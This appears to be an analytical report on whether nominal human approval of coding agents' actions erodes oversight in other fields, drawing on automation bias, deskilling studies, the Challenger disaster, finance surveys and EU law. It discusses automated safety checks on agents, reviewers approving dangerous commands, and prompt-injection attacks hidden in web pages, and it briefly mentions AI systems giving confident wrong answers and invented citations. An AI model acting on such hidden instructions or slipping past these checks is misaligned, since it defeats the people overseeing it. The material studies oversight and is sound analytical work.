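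Even this unusually good record does not show how each screener's detection rate changed from year to year. The researchers had both the displayed and the corrected scores only up to July 2018, less than two years after the tool arrived. The Virginia and Kentucky studies cover longer periods, but they measure how much judges used a tool, not how many of its errors they caught. Regular audits with planted errors would give an office these detection rates within a few years.

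## Whether approval habits spread from coding to other work

In the causal sense, "predicts" means that rubber-stamping coding agents' prompts makes oversight worse elsewhere. Records from job centres and police forces can't show whether this happens, because even before coding agents existed, both had trouble with review that was only nominal. It could happen if software companies carry the defaults they chose for programmers into other products, if people who supervise agents lose skills they need for other reviews, or if organisations get used to unchecked AI in one department and then accept it in the rest.

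### Automated approval outside coding

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, no longer just in Claude Code. Some companies had already gone further on their own, including Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

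The clearest case of coding changing oversight elsewhere is Anthropic's auto mode, which the company tested on coding tasks and then extended to people who may never have written code. Anthropic says the tests helped it strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its published figures cover only Claude Code.

Whether oversight has eroded depends on how it is measured. Users who no longer get a prompt can't refuse the action, so humans review fewer individual actions. But in Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped 89% of dangerous commands and human testers stopped 13.6%, so for commands like those, users have replaced a weak check with a stronger one.

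The swap may be worse for work other than coding, because many mistakes there don't look dangerous. For example, auto mode may not be meant to stop an agent from entering last year's price in a company's price list, and perhaps only the user knows that the price is old.

Suppose the check stops 89% of the errors it was built to recognise and no others. It would outperform reviewers who stop 13.6% of all errors if it was built to recognise at least 15% of errors. But the participants who ruled on every action in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. To outperform reviewers that good, the check would have to be built to recognise more than about two-thirds of errors.

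Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Programmers usually know which systems are live, but an accountant may find it harder to tell which spreadsheet will end up in a tax return. With auto mode on, the accountant also has to remember to check without a prompt.

Much of the AI used outside coding already runs without routine approval. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies. For each of five kinds of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. One of the five was robotic process automation (56%), which repeats fixed steps such as copying invoices into a database. Companies used it long before coding agents existed, so not all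 of this autonomy can have spread from coding.

### Skills that overseers may lose

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. A machine that handles the ordinary cases leaves its operator with the rare, difficult ones and takes away the practice that would have prepared them. Someone who hands work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build up knowledge of the task. Over time, they know less about the work and find it harder to spot problems.

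Mitchell and colleagues suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful. The loop could link coding to other work, since the same model may write code for one customer and summarise benefit files for another. Nobody has yet measured this loop in practice.

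Their position paper draws much of its evidence from people who use AI to write or solve problems, not from people who approve an agent's actions. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must approve actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These points explain why overseeing agents is hard, but not why doing it should make people worse at it.

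Even if skills decline, the loss may stay within one field. Forgetting how to write a database query does not make someone worse at reading mammograms. The loss would spread only if people lost something more general, such as the habit of questioning a plausible answer. Otherwise, each profession would lose its own skills as it adopted its own AI tools, and coding would just be an early example.

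Experiments on how AI affects learning have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one by Shen and Tamkin, in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of that gain remained a week later. In both experiments, people who had the AI do the work for them learned less than those who engaged with it, for instance by asking for explanations. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect motivation.

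These people were learning something new, so the results can't show that anyone lost a skill they already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments do not establish lasting skill loss. It proposes a way to test how well people check answers by themselves after AI help.

In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of developers named declining skills as a problem, although 89.8% said they always or often verify AI-generated code. One participant had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could check that it worked, but not whether the code was sound.

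### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting these growths. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

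The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the doctors missed them in about 60 more patients per 1,000 in the second. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after statistical adjustment. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The season or another change at the centres may also have contributed. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

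A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

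| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after using the AI, but a small decline is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that range, but it is for adenomas rather than polyps. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

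Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The Polish decline might therefore be a temporary lapse that ends once doctors stop using the AI. It would then reflect a habit of relying on the system more than a lost ability, and it would be worst for people who alternate between working with and without the AI.

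A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues counts against this explanation. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors in the study also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Those who were good at finding adenomas from the start improved. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

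The evidence for deskilling is mixed even within one task. All three studies also measured only that task, so they cannot show whether doctors who relied on AI during colonoscopies became less careful in other work, such as reading laboratory results.

### Normalisation of deviance

Organisations can grow careless even if no individual loses any skill. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called one way this happens the normalisation of deviance. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had caused trouble on earlier flights, but engineers made repairs, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, engineers advised against launching in temperatures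 below 53°F. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

Vaughan found that people at NASA had followed its procedures but that their idea of normal had shifted. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. In *System Effects*, she explains that each success set a precedent for the next decision. Schedules and budgets made it hard to stop and thoroughly analyze a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers' account of the risk, so they mostly confirmed it. New staff learned that this was how things were done.

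Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* quotes an essay in which the security writer Johann Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable AI output trigger consequential actions, then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison admits to the same habit in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, which describes giving coding agents nearly unlimited access and feeling reassured each time the computer was unharmed.

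A longer clean record is stronger evidence of safety. Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. If each launch had carried a 3% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 48%. A developer with 1,000 safe sessions has better evidence, because with a 0.3% risk per session, the chance of 1,000 safe sessions in a row would be only 5%. Relaxing after long experience can therefore be sensible. But a clean record is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page the agent reads, because attackers may not have tried yet.

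To show that an organisation has normalised deviance, a researcher would need its original standard, a record of departures from it, and the reasons people gave for accepting them. Suppose a bank requires someone to read every payment over $10,000 that an agent proposes. To meet a deadline, staff approve a batch of 50 unread, and nothing goes wrong. Eventually they approve every batch that way, new colleagues learn to do the same, and managers cite the lack of problems as proof that the practice is safe. It would be an ordinary policy change if the bank had instead tested the agent and changed the rule because the agent performed well.

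By this standard, Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code was not normalisation of deviance, because it tested the check first. A firm that extended auto mode from coding to payroll only because nothing had gone wrong in coding would fit better. The spread of broad standing rules among Claude Code users might also fit, but nobody knows what standard those users started with. Vaughan warns that insiders can be blind to parts of their own culture, so surveys are unlikely to settle such cases. She recommends outside observers who spend time in the organisation.

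### How finance departments check AI

Many finance departments are now adopting agents, so approval habits from coding could plausibly show up there. According to survey data from the market research firm IDC, reported by the Cyprus Mail, 24% of organisations already have agents in production in finance. Depending on the task, 70% to 74% of finance and accounting respondents either review only exceptions or keep people involved in most decisions. The combined figure doesn't show how common each of these very different arrangements is.

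Exceptions are typically items on which the AI's confidence is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are wrong, and the software marks 500 as doubtful, including 60 of the wrong ones. A clerk who reviews only the 500 and catches 80% of the errors among them will stop 48 wrong invoices, while one who reviews all 10,000 and catches 40% of the errors will stop 40. Reviewing exceptions can therefore stop more errors than reviewing everything, partly because errors are more common among the items the clerk sees.

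The 40 wrong invoices that the software rated as high-confidence are the dangerous ones, because nobody looks at them. Such errors seem to be common. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* describes a survey of 270 chief financial officers in which two-thirds said their most common frustration was AI giving confident answers based on incorrect data.

Finance leaders also face the kind of pressure that Vaughan found at NASA. Arora (2026), in *How the race to deploy AI agents is outrunning finance governance*, reports on a survey of more than 1,500 of them for the tax software company Avalara. In the survey, 92% felt personal career pressure to prove that their agents were paying off, 7% said that governance came first, and 30% had not updated their internal controls for AI in the past year. Cost adds to the pressure. An opinion piece in The Business Times,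 *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. A bank with such costs has a reason to cut review, however its programmers handle approval prompts.

Other surveys suggest that finance staff spend a lot of time checking AI output. In the survey ITPro describes, finance teams spent 26% of their week on this, and only 5% of the financial officers would give the board an AI-produced report that no person had reviewed. IT-Online's *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (2026) reports a similar figure, nearly 13 hours a week. In a survey of 600 risk and compliance professionals for Moody's *Navigating the shift*, only 4.5% of organisations trusted AI to act fully autonomously.

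Most of these surveys come from companies with products to sell, and the hours people spend checking don't show how many errors they catch. Still, the answers suggest that programmers' approval habits haven't become the norm in finance.

### Separate habits and better checks

People may keep different habits for different tasks. An accountant might click through an agent's prompts while automating a spreadsheet and still check a tax return line by line. Even within Claude Code, users reject far more plans than permission prompts, although the two involve different kinds of decision. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests otherwise, since how much freedom developers gave an agent depended more on the developer than on the activity. But all of those activities were software work, and someone who trusts agents with every task may not have learned to do so from coding.

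Oversight failures in coding may also lead organisations to design better checks. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. Auto mode's automated check now blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions. IDC, which compares finance staff with developers overloaded with AI-generated code, recommends grouping related alerts and showing the AI's information next to the original documents. A finance department that followed this advice would start with a better review process than programmers had.

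NASA's history is a reason not to count on such lessons. After the Challenger disaster, it replaced managers, began recording every anomaly and gave astronauts a say in launches. But its safety offices were still funded by the programmes they oversaw, and budget and schedule pressure continued. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam. A company that redesigns its prompts but still rewards staff only for speed could repeat its own mistakes.

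### Following the same people in both kinds of work

The most direct test would follow the same people in coding and in another kind of review. A bank could do this with analysts who write small programs and also approve payments. For several months, it would plant wrong payments among the real ones and measure what share each analyst caught. It would then give a random half of the analysts a coding agent with frequent permission prompts and keep planting errors. If detection fell from 60% to 50% among analysts with the agent and from 60% to 58% among the others, the agent would account for about eight points of the decline. A third group using the agent in auto mode would show whether the prompts caused the decline or whether working with an agent was enough.

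Tracking the spread of approval habits within firms is harder, because managers who are keen on automation may automate both coding and finance without one decision influencing the other. Researchers would need to know when each department relaxed its approval rules and what reasons it gave. If managers wrote in a memo that payments could be approved unread because the coding agents had a clean record, that would be good evidence that the habit had spread.

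No study of either kind seems to exist yet. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how oversight abilities decline across different uses of AI. But separate studies of programmers, doctors and accountants would not show whether one group's habits had caused another's.

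## Whether nominal review mainly shifts blame

Some critics argue that many reviewers in high-stakes work have too little time, information or authority to stop many errors, and mainly serve to take the blame in place of the people who built or bought the system. The inference from coding prompts instead treats weak oversight as a problem of attention, and assumes that reviewers could stop errors if they looked.

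### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped one of the plant's two cooling circuits, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also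 had no direct reading of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had kept the reactor running. Engineers had also designed a control room that hid what the operators most needed to know.

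Elish writes more about public perceptions of blame than about court judgments. The accidents are famous, and they show how blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes a broader argument about governments. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. The argument has three steps:

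1. People are unable to perform the oversight that these policies assign to them.
2. The policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them.
3. Responsibility for mistakes moves from the agencies and companies that chose and built the system to the frontline staff who sign the decisions.

A good deal of evidence supports the first step. About 90% of the pretrial judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they could overrule, and Polish counsellors sometimes accepted profiles they knew were wrong. But "unable" is too strong, because child welfare screeners in Allegheny County often made up for their tool's mistakes. People can oversee an algorithm under some conditions, and an agency won't know whether its own staff can unless it tests them.

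As a remedy, Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically. Allegheny County might have passed after a trial period, but the Polish system probably would not have.

The second step is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done if they couldn't have promised human review. Poland's ministry called its profiling system advisory, but we can't know whether it would have dropped the system without that label. The claim is at least plausible. European law restricts decisions made "solely" by machines, so adding a human signature may make a system legal as well as respectable.

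For the third step, Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a mistaken facial recognition match. The police department disciplined a detective and a commander, while the police chief and the technology's vendors blamed its users. This looks like a moral crumple zone, but the detective may have been able to check the match against other evidence before the arrest, in which case some of the blame was deserved.

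### A test for meaningful review

We can tell deserved blame from a moral crumple zone by asking whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome without penalty, given the time, information and authority they had. If not, the review was nominal. A reviewer who could have changed it but approved without looking was rubber-stamping and shares the blame.

Lawyers who file citations invented by an AI system clearly could have kept them out of the filing. Checking a citation takes minutes, and nobody punishes a lawyer for deleting a fake one. A court that fines these lawyers isn't using them as a "moral crumple zone" (people blamed for a failure they had little control over), even if the AI system also performed badly.

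The answer is less obvious for the three reviewers below.

| | Developer at a permission prompt | Spanish police officer with a risk score | Physician signing denials in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually the developer's own choice | A couple of hours, but with many other cases | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Information | Sometimes missing from the prompt | The officer's own interview | In a file the physician doesn't open |
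| Authority | Can refuse | Can change the rating | Can presumably refuse to sign |
| Penalty for disagreeing | Slower work | Possibly blame, and more protection to arrange | Unknown |

Of the people asked to approve an AI's actions, developers usually have the best chance of reviewing them properly, but they may lack the information to do so. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that several coding agents ask people to approve shell commands they can't realistically assess in the time available. Lumbroso calls this a checkpoint and distinguishes it from review that requires understanding. A developer who approves a script with harmful code buried inside it may therefore have reviewed it only nominally. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a command whose danger was visible on the screen, and they could have refused it.

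The Spanish officer was also formally able to change the outcome, but an officer with a heavy caseload may not have time to interview the neighbours. Whether an officer could actually have changed the outcome can therefore vary from case to case.

The physician at Cigna fails the test for lack of time alone. The physician could still refuse to work this way, and some people would say a professional should. Being able to refuse makes the physician partly responsible for taking part in the arrangement, but the signature still isn't a review of the patient's claim.

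After a mistake, investigators can easily overestimate how much time a reviewer had. The benefits officer with 1,200 files a day could spend five minutes on any one of them and hardly affect the rest, but five minutes on every file would take 100 hours. If the agency wrongly stops one family's payments, an investigator will open that family's file, find the mistake in five minutes and may conclude that the officer could have done the same. But before the mistake was known, the officer had no reason to pick that file out of 1,200. A fair test of whether the officer had enough time therefore has to consider the whole day's work.

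Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses similar criteria. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says human involvement has to be more than "a token gesture". Reviewers should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system and consider the relevant data. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The list, which the regulator says isn't exhaustive, doesn't cover reviewers' caseloads or what happens to reviewers who disagree with the system.

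Written records can help outsiders apply the test. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. An officer might write, "I accepted the low rating because the husband has moved abroad; if he returns, it should be higher." A colleague can check that reasoning, but can't tell from a signature alone whether the officer thought about the case at all.

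Two reviewers who could both have stopped a mistake may deserve different amounts of blame. Many developers chose their coding agent, can switch it off and benefit from its speed. If they approve commands unread, they take a risk partly for their own gain. The Spanish officer didn't choose VioGén, and at Cigna the time saved reduced the company's costs. A developer whose employer requires the agent and counts finished tasks is in much the same position as the officer.

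### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

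Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which creates an incentive for nominal review. Suppose a lender's software rejects an application and an employee confirms the result without reading it. The lender can then argue that a person made the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details, citing business confidentiality. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

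The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The EU court ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22, so SCHUFA would need one of the exceptions. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision officially made by the lender, and the lender generally couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

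This moves responsibility from the organisation that signs the decision back to the one that built the system, which is the opposite of what a moral crumple zone does. But the ruling depends on how the score is used. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the factual finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals. A scoring company might avoid Article 22 if its clients departed from the score more often, even without good reason.

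The rules may also change under a proposal, which the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected to in March, that would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In Britain, the rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an officer's signature alone doesn't make it a human decision.

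The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the systems themselves. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate, so the double check may be missing in cases like the Detroit arrest.

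These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 (the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, it is now 2 August 2028.

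Even once the duties apply, making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much. In Skitka's experiments, reminders to verify had no detectable effect, and training about typical errors helped only partly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 sets no limit on workload, so an agency can give its officers training and an override button and still assign each of them 1,200 files a day.

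### If review was nominal from the start

Where review has always been nominal, there is little oversight to erode. If reviewers stop 5% of errors in their first year, detection can fall by at most five percentage points after that. The Polish job centres and Cigna seem to be such cases, and developers' rubber-stamping doesn't predict a decline there. At most, it draws attention to an existing defect, a problem at least as old as Three Mile Island.

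Anthropic's testers and Cigna's doctors also had different reasons for approving most of what they saw. The testers could have stopped the dangerous command by reading it, but a more attentive doctor would still have had no time to open the file. We can therefore learn little about one group from evidence about the other. This counts against generalizing from coding to high-stakes oversight, though it doesn't improve the outlook for that oversight.

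Coding may be more useful for predicting what happens after a reform. Suppose a benefits agency responds to critics by giving its officers enough time, the full file and protection from reprisals, so that they have a real opportunity to stop mistakes. Many developers already have such an opportunity and still approve dangerous commands. The reform would remove one cause of bad decisions, but the officers might still approve them for other reasons.

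Oversight can also erode where it works at first. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which direct answers from AI systems were associated with growing reliance over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola warns that human oversight can turn into "procedural theater", which implies that it could have been more effective before. The prediction of erosion is therefore most relevant to places like the Allegheny hotline, where reviewers do catch mistakes and could get worse at it.

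### Who answers for mistakes

One argument for keeping nominal review is that a named reviewer gives the people affected someone to appeal to. If they receive a letter with only "the system has decided" and no official's name, they have nobody to call.

A name may help people begin an appeal, but they need an institution that has the relevant information and must give them an answer. In the SCHUFA case, the woman knew who had refused her the loan, but a lender generally can't explain how SCHUFA calculates its scores. She complained to a regulator and then went to court to get the information from SCHUFA itself. In the Spanish case of Stefany González Escarraman, a judge signed the refusal of a restraining order, but the family won its case against the state. Medicare Advantage patients who appeal a denial deal with the insurer, no matter who signed it.

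Another argument is that liability may push institutions to fund real review. A police force that has to pay for wrongful arrests has a reason to give its detectives more time and better training.

Detroit provides some support for this. The police department disciplined individual officers, but Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, also sued the city. In 2024 the city settled, paying $300,000 and agreeing that police would no longer arrest people based on facial recognition results alone. In this case, suing the institution led to a rule that requires more investigation, though more than four years after the arrest.

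Whether an agency has enough financial incentive to do real review depends on how often victims make successful claims. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. Nominal review stops 10% of the mistakes. Real review would stop 60%, but it takes five more minutes per decision, which costs $5 if a reviewer earns $60 an hour. The agency would spend another $500,000 to prevent 500 more mistakes, or $1,000 each. If only one victim in ten makes a successful claim, real review saves the agency money only when the average claim costs more than $10,000. If the agency can shift some of the cost of claims to the official who signed, it has even less reason to pay for real review.

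Since 2018, the GDPR has given organisations that want to stay outside its restrictions on automated decisions a legal reason to make human involvement real. Yet in a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the ICO (2026) still refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Perhaps the most worrying possibility is that nobody would be answerable without a reviewer. If software stops a family's benefit on its own, the agency may blame the vendor, the vendor may blame the agency's data, and the family may get nothing from either.

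Elish discusses a case in which the blame fell on the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technician's screen wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. They could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Numerous lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the software.

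In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. But the safety driver at the wheel was looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

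The driver deserved some of the blame, because she had a duty to watch the road and could have braked. But her job required her to stay alert while a machine did nearly all the driving, which people are known to do badly. Her presence gave prosecutors an obvious person to charge. We can't tell whether they would have charged Uber if the car had been empty.

The two cases suggest that victims can hold a company responsible even when there was no human reviewer, at least if its product has a clear defect. Doing so is harder when a system works as intended and still harms someone. Even if a low VioGén rating was a sound forecast, an attack can follow, and a family that sues may then find no fault in the software. In such cases, somebody has to be responsible for the decision to use the system.

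That person could be a senior official who approves the system, sets the reviewers' workload and signs a statement that tests have shown the reviewers can catch the system's mistakes. Unlike an officer with 24 seconds per file, the senior official would have the time and authority to insist on better conditions, and could fairly be blamed for not doing so.
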